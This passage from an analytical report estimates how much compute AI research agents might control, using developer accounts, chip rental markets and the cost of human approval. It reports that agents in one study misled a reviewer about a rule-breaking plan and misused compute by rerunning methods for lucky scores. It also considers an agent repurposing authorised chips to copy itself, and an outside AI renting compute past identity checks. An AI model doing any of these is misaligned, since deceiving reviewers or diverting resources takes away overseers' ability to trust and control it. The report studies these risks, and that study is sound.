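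A monitor rather than a person approved each job, so this was discretionary compute, though there was very little of it. Five agents running for the full 48 hours at the study's rate of about $4 per agent-hour would use $960 of inference. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which at half an hour each makes 75 chip-hours of training, or $150 at $2 per chip-hour. Scoring cost extra, and an H200 may rent for more than $2 an hour, but running the agents probably cost more than the training. In the invented duplicates project, the experiment cost more than the agent, at $1,920 compared with $300. The ratio depends heavily on the size of the models, and a frontier developer's experiments can be far larger than these.

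At the same $4 per hour, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use about $2.9 million of inference a day, or a little over $1 billion a year. This estimate is rough because agents doing other work may use many more tokens, or far fewer if they are waiting for someone.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher was paid $150 per hour for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

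The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could try something, see the score and try again. The agents' reported result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A researcher with 150 attempts might have done much better than with one. The agents' advantage may have come largely from their experiment budget and from being cheap enough to run around the clock.

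Another result fits that explanation. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. When an attempt takes half an hour and returns a clear score, a good starting idea may not help much, because agents can quickly find another. They would have less of that advantage if each attempt took a week and a thousand chips. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

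The agents also misused a little of their compute. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These reruns were a minor diversion of compute granted for finding better methods. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the reported results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

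In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a model much closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This model was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

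That comparison favours the agent, because it was working to raise this particular score, while production training has to cover more than ten failures. Still, only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, greatly changed the model's measured behaviour. A misaligned agent might be able to do comparable damage with just as few.

### When there is no score to climb

Both experiments gave agents a number to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets their errors go unnoticed.

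When a program can score every attempt, an agent can make up for mediocre judgement by trying many things. On an open-ended question, it has to decide for itself whether a result is interesting or even correct. If the researcher in the duplicates project asked why deleting duplicates helps, rather than which filter strength scores best, an agent could run hundreds of clean experiments and still have no score it could use to pick the right explanation.

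An agent could therefore be good enough at engineering to use a large experiment budget but unable to tell which experiments are worth running. A developer that gave such an agent thousands of chips might get many competent experiments and few useful results. This is a commercial reason to keep people in charge of the larger decisions, separate from any concern about misalignment. The reason weakens as agents' judgement improves, and it is already weak for problems where results can be scored automatically and reliably.

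### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that affected the use of compute without holding a budget for it. Engineers supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system scores the new versions, and the models build on the better ones in the next round.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes unused until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for matching jobs to machines, using a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google put the resulting rule into use and reported that it recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute.

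The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found kept affecting where jobs ran after the search had finished. But AlphaEvolve couldn't decide how the recovered compute was used or start its own jobs on it. The rule only compared the processors and memory a job needed with what each machine had free, so it had no direct way to favour one research project over another. It was also a short piece of readable code, so engineers could inspect it before using it.

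An agent that divides compute among research projects would need to know much more, including what each project is for and how well it is going. It would also make a new judgement each month rather than produce a fixed rule that people could study. AlphaEvolve is therefore reassuring about one way of using AI to manage compute, but it is little guide to how OpenAI's and Anthropic's research agents might do it.

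Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". This is vaguer than OpenAI's target of March 2028, and it does not establish how much compute Google DeepMind would let such a system control.

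## How much compute AI developers spend on research

Research agents can't control more compute than their developer has. Most developers publish little about how they divide their compute. Outsiders know the most about OpenAI's spending in 2024, because journalists saw some of the company's financial documents and Epoch AI used the journalists' reports to estimate how OpenAI divided the money.

### OpenAI in 2024

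The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. From their reports, Epoch AI takes 2024 figures of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Because amortizing spreads a cost across several years' accounts, OpenAI may have paid more than $1 billion for research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion.

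Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research in these accounts. Epoch AI therefore adds the two together, which gives $5 billion for research compute, counting final training runs as research. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, so research makes up almost three quarters of it. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its payments to cloud companies cover nearly all the compute it used. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

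The doubling is a guess. Without it, research compute would be $4 billion, and with a four-year spread it would be $7 billion. The 2024 accounts might also include part of the cost of 2023's research compute. If so, doubling the figure overstates what OpenAI spent in 2024.

The documents were written before the end of the year, so they also rely on projections for the last quarter. As a check, Epoch AI compares them with OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so its costs must have been well above that. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about half its revenue, which is plausible. This check would catch a gross error, but probably not an error of a billion dollars.

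Epoch AI next estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model usually comes out some months after its training. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the chips, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, than about the number of calculations. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Values near the middle (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give about $390 million.

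For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. It estimated 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o, which would cost about $22 million to $112 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. OpenAI built its reasoning models, such as o1, by further training existing models, and Epoch AI assumed this took 1 to 30% of the compute used to train the original model.

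The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, which Denain and Wu put at 9.6% of research compute. That leaves about $4.5 billion of experimental compute. Because this figure comes from subtraction rather than a count of experiments, it also includes compute for models that OpenAI trained but never released.

It is much more certain that final runs made up less than half of research compute spending than what their exact share was. Their share would be about 12% if the total were $4 billion and about 7% if it were $7 billion. To make up half of the $5 billion, final runs would need to have cost five times as much as Epoch AI estimates.

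### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Their research spending therefore comes from official documents rather than press reports, though Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs. In this table, the dollar amounts in the last two rows follow from the shares:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
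|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs, share of research compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Experimental compute | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. But that figure is too low, because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research that led up to them.

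The period given for MiniMax's spending may also be wrong. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for January to September 2025, nearly the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the true twelve-month total was higher, final runs took a smaller share of it.

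Another reason Z.ai's share could be too high is that its research figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns.

Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations to see how uncertainty about chip prices and utilisation affects the results. Each simulation used one price and one utilisation rate for all models, because a wrong guess about the price of chips would make every run look too cheap or too expensive at once. For reinforcement learning, they give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of a run, so the lower range would raise the share of final runs at any company that used a lot of reinforcement learning.

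None of these problems is big enough to make final runs account for most of the research compute at either company. Both companies also spent far more on research compute than on serving customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year. Research made up about 79% of total compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

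### Why a leader may need more experiments

A company at the frontier doesn't know which of its ideas will work, but a company a year behind can often find out cheaply. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve training and only one works on large models. Testing each idea costs $10 million, and so does the final training run. The leader tests all ten ideas before its final run, so that run takes 9% of its research compute. A follower that has heard which idea worked tests only that one, so its final run takes 50%.

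Denain and Wu describe several ways a follower could learn what a rival has discovered. It could read publications, hear rumours, study how the rival's model behaves or train on that model's output. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this kind of learning, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

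Even MiniMax put more than three quarters of its research compute into work other than final training runs, so followers evidently still need to do a lot of experiments. The theory is also about the share of compute that goes to experiments, not the amount. OpenAI's experimental compute was about 40 times MiniMax's, mostly because OpenAI had far more compute of every kind.

Experimental compute can grow while final training runs get smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this probably happened with GPT-5. OpenAI had learned to get more out of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which models such as o1 learn to reason. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the older methods spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, it gets the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining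 and the same amount as before on post-training.

Scaling up post-training methods took a lot of testing, especially on big models. GPT-5's final training run therefore used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. If so, final runs may have taken less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute for final runs to be temporary, because post-training would soon need a lot of compute too, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

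### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Both figures come from The Information and include final training runs as well as experiments.

It agrees fairly well with later estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, including some $8 billion on research.

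OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show total costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The writer Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Close to half of the total, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, although some of that money may have paid for things other than compute.

The $50 billion for 2026 is total compute spending, and research is only part of it. If research got half, as in 2025, that would be $25 billion. But inference grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, and its share could grow further. The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that developers would rather avoid this, because a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers is more or less conceding that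 better models are no longer worth the investment.

### Anthropic's accounts

Based on figures in The Information, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. It derived another $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's reported revenue and gross margin, for a total of $6.8 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus lists $7.33 billion for total compute and infrastructure that year, according to Inc. Russia. The earlier figures were therefore about right, or they left out some of the infrastructure.

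More detail came with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the compute spending like this:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
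| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware, and the last is the total minus the other rows. The $5.93 billion includes all internal use of Claude, from the inference of Anthropic's research agents to an accountant's questions about a spreadsheet, so it is not quite a minimum for research compute. The row also combines experiments with final training runs, so it gives no direct figure for experimental compute.

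Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, although revenue grew 14-fold. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites a similar figure of about 25% from the Financial Times. At OpenAI, the share spent on serving customers rose between 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that it manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In principle, it could have served more customers by running fewer experiments, but it apparently valued the research enough to keep running them. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Because the chips are shared, the research budget can shrink quickly if Anthropic decides that customers need them more.

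Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in those three months. That is more than they cost in the whole first half of the year. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, over half of the company's operating expenses.

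Part of the jump came from higher prices. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year contracts, so its spending probably grew faster than its supply of compute. If training, research and internal use took two thirds of the third-quarter total, as in the first half, they cost about $6.6 billion. But Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply, so a larger share of compute than usual may have gone to customers.

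Anthropic's compute spending has also grown steeply over the longer term. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) compares an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Anthropic also has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It could use that capacity for either research or customers.

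The next table separates the three kinds of compute. The last column's entries for 2025 and 2026 are based on the assumption that final runs use between 10 and 25% of research compute, which is roughly the range across OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer and period | Total compute | Research compute | Experimental compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
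| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | $9 billion, projected | $6.8 to $8.1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion, committed | $25 billion, if half | $19 to $22.5 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.1 to $3.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9 billion | $5.9 billion, with internal use | $4.4 to $5.3 billion |

Google DeepMind is missing because it is part of Google, which also uses its chips for many other things. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but the estimate has a wide range and does not separate research from serving customers.

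### The agents' share

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a forecast of how a leading company would divide its compute among research agents, experiments, training and customers. These are the right categories for judging how much compute agents might control, but the accounts published since then separate only customers from the rest. The share going to customers has moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a forecaster can't extrapolate one trend for both.

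The comparison for research agents can only be rough. We estimated earlier that inference for Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost a little over $1 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, the company spent money on training, research and internal use at a rate of about $12 billion a year, so running the agents would take around 9% of that. The cost of the experiments the agents start would be part of the other 91%.

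No developer appears to publish the share of its experimental compute that agents direct. OpenAI reports what its agents cost to run, and Anthropic reports how much of the work Claude leads, but neither figure can be converted into the chip-hours that agents allocate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute only as a total.

Agents would get much more compute than before even if OpenAI didn't trust them with a larger share of its budget. In 2024, 1% of OpenAI's experimental compute was worth about $45 million. In 2026, the same share would be worth around $200 million if research gets half of the $50 billion.

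## Research compute compared with compute for sale

To match a grant of $200 million, an AI outside OpenAI would need both the money and someone willing to rent it the chips. If it had the money and a registered company through which to spend it, a developer might still be able to give its own agents more compute than this AI could buy, depending on what compute costs and how much is for sale.

### Where an AI could buy compute

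Large clouds, such as Amazon's and Google's, rent out AI chips along with ordinary computing services. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, rent out mainly AI chips. Small marketplaces list spare chips from many owners, sometimes one at a time. AI developers also sell access to their models by the token.

Sellers usually quote chip prices per GPU-hour, and the most common benchmark is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. The Amazon price below comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The Google price and the lowest prices come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The two mid-October averages come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The price for the marketplace Akash comes from its own guide, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari,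 2026).

| Seller | Price per H100-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $11.06 | On-demand list price, July 2026 |
| Amazon | $5.97 | Prepaid block of capacity, October 2026 |
| 34 providers of various kinds | $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 |
| Specialist clouds | $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 |
| Akash | $2.73 | Advertised price, autumn 2026 |
| Cheapest marketplaces and small clouds | $1.38 to $1.49 | Lowest advertised prices, July 2026 |

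The most expensive H100 here costs eight times as much as the cheapest, though the chips are nearly identical. Buyers are partly paying for where the chips are and how they are connected. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them, which a marketplace of scattered machines can't offer.

Most of the money in this market is spent on long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, rentals of under three months often use leftover capacity. Most large specialist clouds prefer to rent for at least a year, and smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The leading developers sign for four or five years, often for blocks equivalent to 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it knows the market well but has some stake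 in the market being busy.

Buyers usually pay part of the price up front. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assumes a 25% prepayment on contracts of three months or more. In March 2026, a one-year contract cost $2.35 per H100-hour, so 1,000 H100s for a year would have cost $20.6 million, with about $5.1 million due at the start.

There is much less public evidence on identity checks than on prices, and most of it concerns Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has verbally told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Sellers and their banks also care about a customer's credit. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, describes a planned $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave tied to a contract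 with Meta, and argues that the banks are really relying on Meta's credit.

Neither kind of check would reveal whether an AI was behind an order. A company with an American address and a good payment record might pass both. SemiAnalysis has also heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them, in which case the original provider may not know who is using its chips. A new company asking for 10,000 chips would probably face many more questions than one asking for eight.

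Metered access is the easiest to buy, since it needs no long contract and no engineers to maintain the machines. It has also become much cheaper. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. But the customer gets only the output of a model that another company trained and may be monitoring. Metered access can therefore cover agent inference but not most of an experiment budget, because a researcher who wants to try a new way of training a model needs the chips themselves.

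### Converting dollars into chips

A year has 8,760 hours, so the number of chips that a budget can rent for a year is

$$\text{GPU-years} = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{price per GPU-hour} \times 8760}$$

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, one GPU-year costs about $21,900, so the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025 would buy about 411,000 GPU-years. The same budget would buy about 375,000 at the mid-October price of $2.74 and about 291,000 at the advertised median of $3.53.

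The number of GPU-years a research budget would buy depends a lot on the date. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour, so $9 billion would have bought about 604,000 GPU-years. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research, that $25 billion would buy about 1.04 million GPU-years at $2.74 an hour.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides a way to check the 2025 figure without using prices. It estimates OpenAI's compute from the electrical power of its data centres and expresses it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. OpenAI had around 400,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. If its compute grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Research used roughly half of that, or about 450,000, which is fairly close to the 411,000 from the simple sum.

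This calculation leaves out several things. A customer who commits to five years and helps design the cluster may pay much less than one who rents chips at short notice. OpenAI also mostly uses newer chips than the H100, which cost more per hour. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That is about 2.6 times the H100's October price, so a B300 has to do more than about 2.6 times as much work per hour to be the better buy. A GPU-year also includes the hours when the chip is idle.

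### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but newly sold chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14%.

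Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the total, but this is less certain. Its median estimates for the five, published in September 2026, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if the total is 16 million, but 51% if it is 12 million. The estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta are especially rough.

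If the true share is around 40%, some 10 million H100-equivalents were running elsewhere, over ten times what OpenAI's research was using. An AI with money could in theory match any grant by renting a tiny part of that. But nearly all of those chips already have a user, so a new buyer who wanted them quickly would have to persuade somebody to give them up. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and much of what their AI labs don't use runs recommendation systems or serves Google's cloud customers. Epoch AI suggests that smaller language-model developers, people running freely available models, and work on video, biology and robotics account for much of the rest.

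The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two start with 20% and increase their compute fourfold each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Unless the supply of chips grows faster, a wealthy AI outside these companies would then compete with everyone else for the remaining 20%.

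### The shortage of 2026

In early 2026 it was hard to rent even a small cluster. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. A cluster matching the 411,000 GPU-years would be more than 6,000 times as large. SemiAnalysis's price history shows on-demand H100s sold out from February to April, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

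AI developers renewed contracts on older chips while they waited for new data centres, so those chips never came back onto the market. Kress said in November that some customers agreed to pay up to twice their original rate when they renewed. Her company makes the chips, but data from Ornn, a trading platform for compute, also show a steep rise. Rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

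Demand for tokens helps explain why chip rents rose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Token prices could still fall if each chip-hour yielded many more tokens than before.

Prices also moved quickly. The H100 price on Ornn rose 22% in a month to $3.28 on 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The mid-October figure of $2.74 comes from a different measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects a fall in price.

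The shortage seems to have eased late in the year, at least for newer chips. The price of the B300 fell by 7% in the first weeks of November, after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute tracks these prices, said in a Bloomberg interview published in The Business Times that data centres in Asia had been counting on Chinese customers and were now trying to find American ones. Waters writes that on 25 November SemiAnalysis reported price cuts of up to 35% on SpaceX's newest chips. This is a second-hand account from a newsletter writer who expects an AI bust. If it is right, an AI with money could have obtained compute much more easily in late November than in March.

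### SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with Anthropic and Google, but in 2026 SpaceX began renting large amounts of compute to both competitors. Willison (2026) quotes the filing in which SpaceX disclosed the first of these deals in May. Under the deal, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in the Colossus data centres in Memphis, and either company could end it with 90 days' notice. The total would be nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

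Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its own models because of communication delays with its other data centres and mismatches between chips. Capacity on this scale apparently became available because its owner couldn't make good use of it, and other buyers can't count on that.

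Google's deal was smaller but more expensive per chip. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs and related infrastructure (Tekin, 2026, *SpaceX lands major AI computing contracts with Anthropic, Google*). That comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than four times the going rate for an H100. The infrastructure and the type of chip may explain some of the difference. Google was willing to pay this much even though it already owns more AI compute than any other company.

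SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, as Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Most of it came from renting out data centres rather than from Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Anthropic has since expanded its commitments, which could total $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

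These deals are the best evidence against the claim that nobody could quickly obtain a frontier-sized cluster from outside. SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic in May, and the capacity was ramping up in May and June. But Anthropic was one of the fastest-growing companies in history, and even it had limited assurance of keeping the capacity. Musk said that SpaceX wanted to be able to take it back for its own use. An AI that rented chips this way would depend on the supplier's plans, much as an agent inside a developer depends on the developer's plans.

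### How large a grant the market could match

OpenAI's experimental compute for 2026 is worth roughly $20 billion if research gets half of the company's compute spending. The next table converts several possible shares of that $20 billion into H100s at $2.74 an hour and compares them with rental deals. Both Chinese examples in the table come from Tom's Hardware.

| Share that agents control | Value for the year | H100s for a year | Deal of comparable size |
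|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | 8,300 | Moonshot's talks about renting 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe |
| 10% | $2 billion | 83,000 | Tencent's lease of 100,000 GPUs from Oracle |
| 50% | $10 billion | 417,000 | Nearly twice the number of chips in Colossus 1 |

Some of the deals involve newer chips, so they provide more compute than their chip counts suggest. The market can clearly supply as much compute as a 1% grant. A company with $200 million and decent credit could probably rent 8,000 chips if it were willing to wait. Only a few companies in the world sign contracts comparable to a 10% grant, and the only realistic customers for the equivalent of a 50% grant are the leading developers and the largest technology companies.

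An outside AI would probably run out of money long before it ran out of chips to rent. With $10 million, it could rent about 417 H100s for a year, a twentieth of the 1% grant. The claim about size is therefore quite likely true even if agents control a small share of a developer's experiments, mainly because it is hard to see how an AI would get hundreds of millions of dollars. The shortage of chips would matter more if an AI had billions.

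### Larger than a trading fund?

Automated trading is a counterexample to the stronger claim that experimental compute will be the largest resource *anyone* entrusts to an AI. The biggest quantitative hedge funds manage tens of billions of dollars each, and at some of them software chooses most of the trades. Such a fund's assets are already worth more than all the experimental compute that OpenAI is likely to have in 2026.

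The dollar comparison is a little unfair to compute, because a fund still has most of its capital after a year of trading, while a developer uses up its compute budget. The agents' $200 million would pay for a year of work, and the developer would have to renew it for the work to continue. Trading systems are even further ahead on this measure, since they can keep using the same money.

But a trading system is usually a narrow program. It can buy and sell certain assets within limits that people set, and it can't spend the fund's money on lawyers or data centres. A research agent is a general system, and it could use chips that its developer had authorised only for testing a training method to run more copies of itself or train a successor.

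If "largest" means the most dollars controlled by an automated system, the claim is false today and may stay false for years. It is much more plausible if "largest" means the largest resource that anyone gives to a *general* AI with broad freedom over its use. Under the second meaning, how much freedom agents actually have matters as much as the size of their budget. Agents may have less room to act with a $10 billion allocation in which a person approves every job than with a $10 million quota that nobody checks.

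## Whether a person approves each experiment

Whether a person should approve an agent's jobs depends on how long the wait would delay the work and leave chips idle, and on what a review is likely to catch.

### What waiting costs

Amdahl's law, which Pistillo and colleagues use to explain the pressure to drop approval, also sets a ceiling. If agents do a fraction *p* of the work, even infinitely fast agents can speed up the whole by no more than

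$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Suppose people spend 20% of a research cycle approving jobs, answering questions and reading results. Then *p* is 0.8, and the cycle can get at most five times faster. The next table shows how the speedup approaches that limit.

| Agents' speed-up | Whole cycle's speed-up | People's share of the remaining time | Extra speed from halving people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 11% |
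| 2 times | 1.7 times | 33% | 20% |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% | 56% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% | 93% |

Once agents work ten times faster, halving people's time is worth more than most technical improvements, and approvals are an obvious place to look.

The table leaves out the time experiments take to run, which depends on the chips. Suppose that people account for 20% of the cycle, training runs for 50% and agents' work for 30%. Infinitely fast agents would make the cycle about 1.4 times faster, and removing people as well would make it another 40% faster. A company might reasonably forgo that second speedup, large as it is, if the people catch expensive mistakes.

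Waiting can also waste chips. If an agent reserves 1,000 GPUs and nobody looks at its request for four hours, the company loses 4,000 GPU-hours, worth $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour or about $11,000 at the mid-October price of $2.74. At $150 an hour, $8,000 would pay for 53 hours of a researcher's time, so the loss is at least as good a reason to keep a reviewer on call as to remove the review.

A well-run cluster shouldn't leave chips idle while an experiment waits for approval. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, and a scheduler can give them to other jobs until the approval arrives. If the experiment would have spent four hours in a queue, a review during that time doesn't delay it. This works less well for very large jobs, because the scheduler may have to keep some chips free while it gathers enough in one place, though it can run short jobs on them in the meantime.

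Even on a shared cluster, waiting for approval delays the project. Suppose an agent needs ten runs, each of which depends on the result of the last and waits four hours for approval. The waits lengthen the project from 5 hours to 45 if each run takes half an hour, but only from 20 days to just under 22 if each run takes two days.

### Claude's idle time

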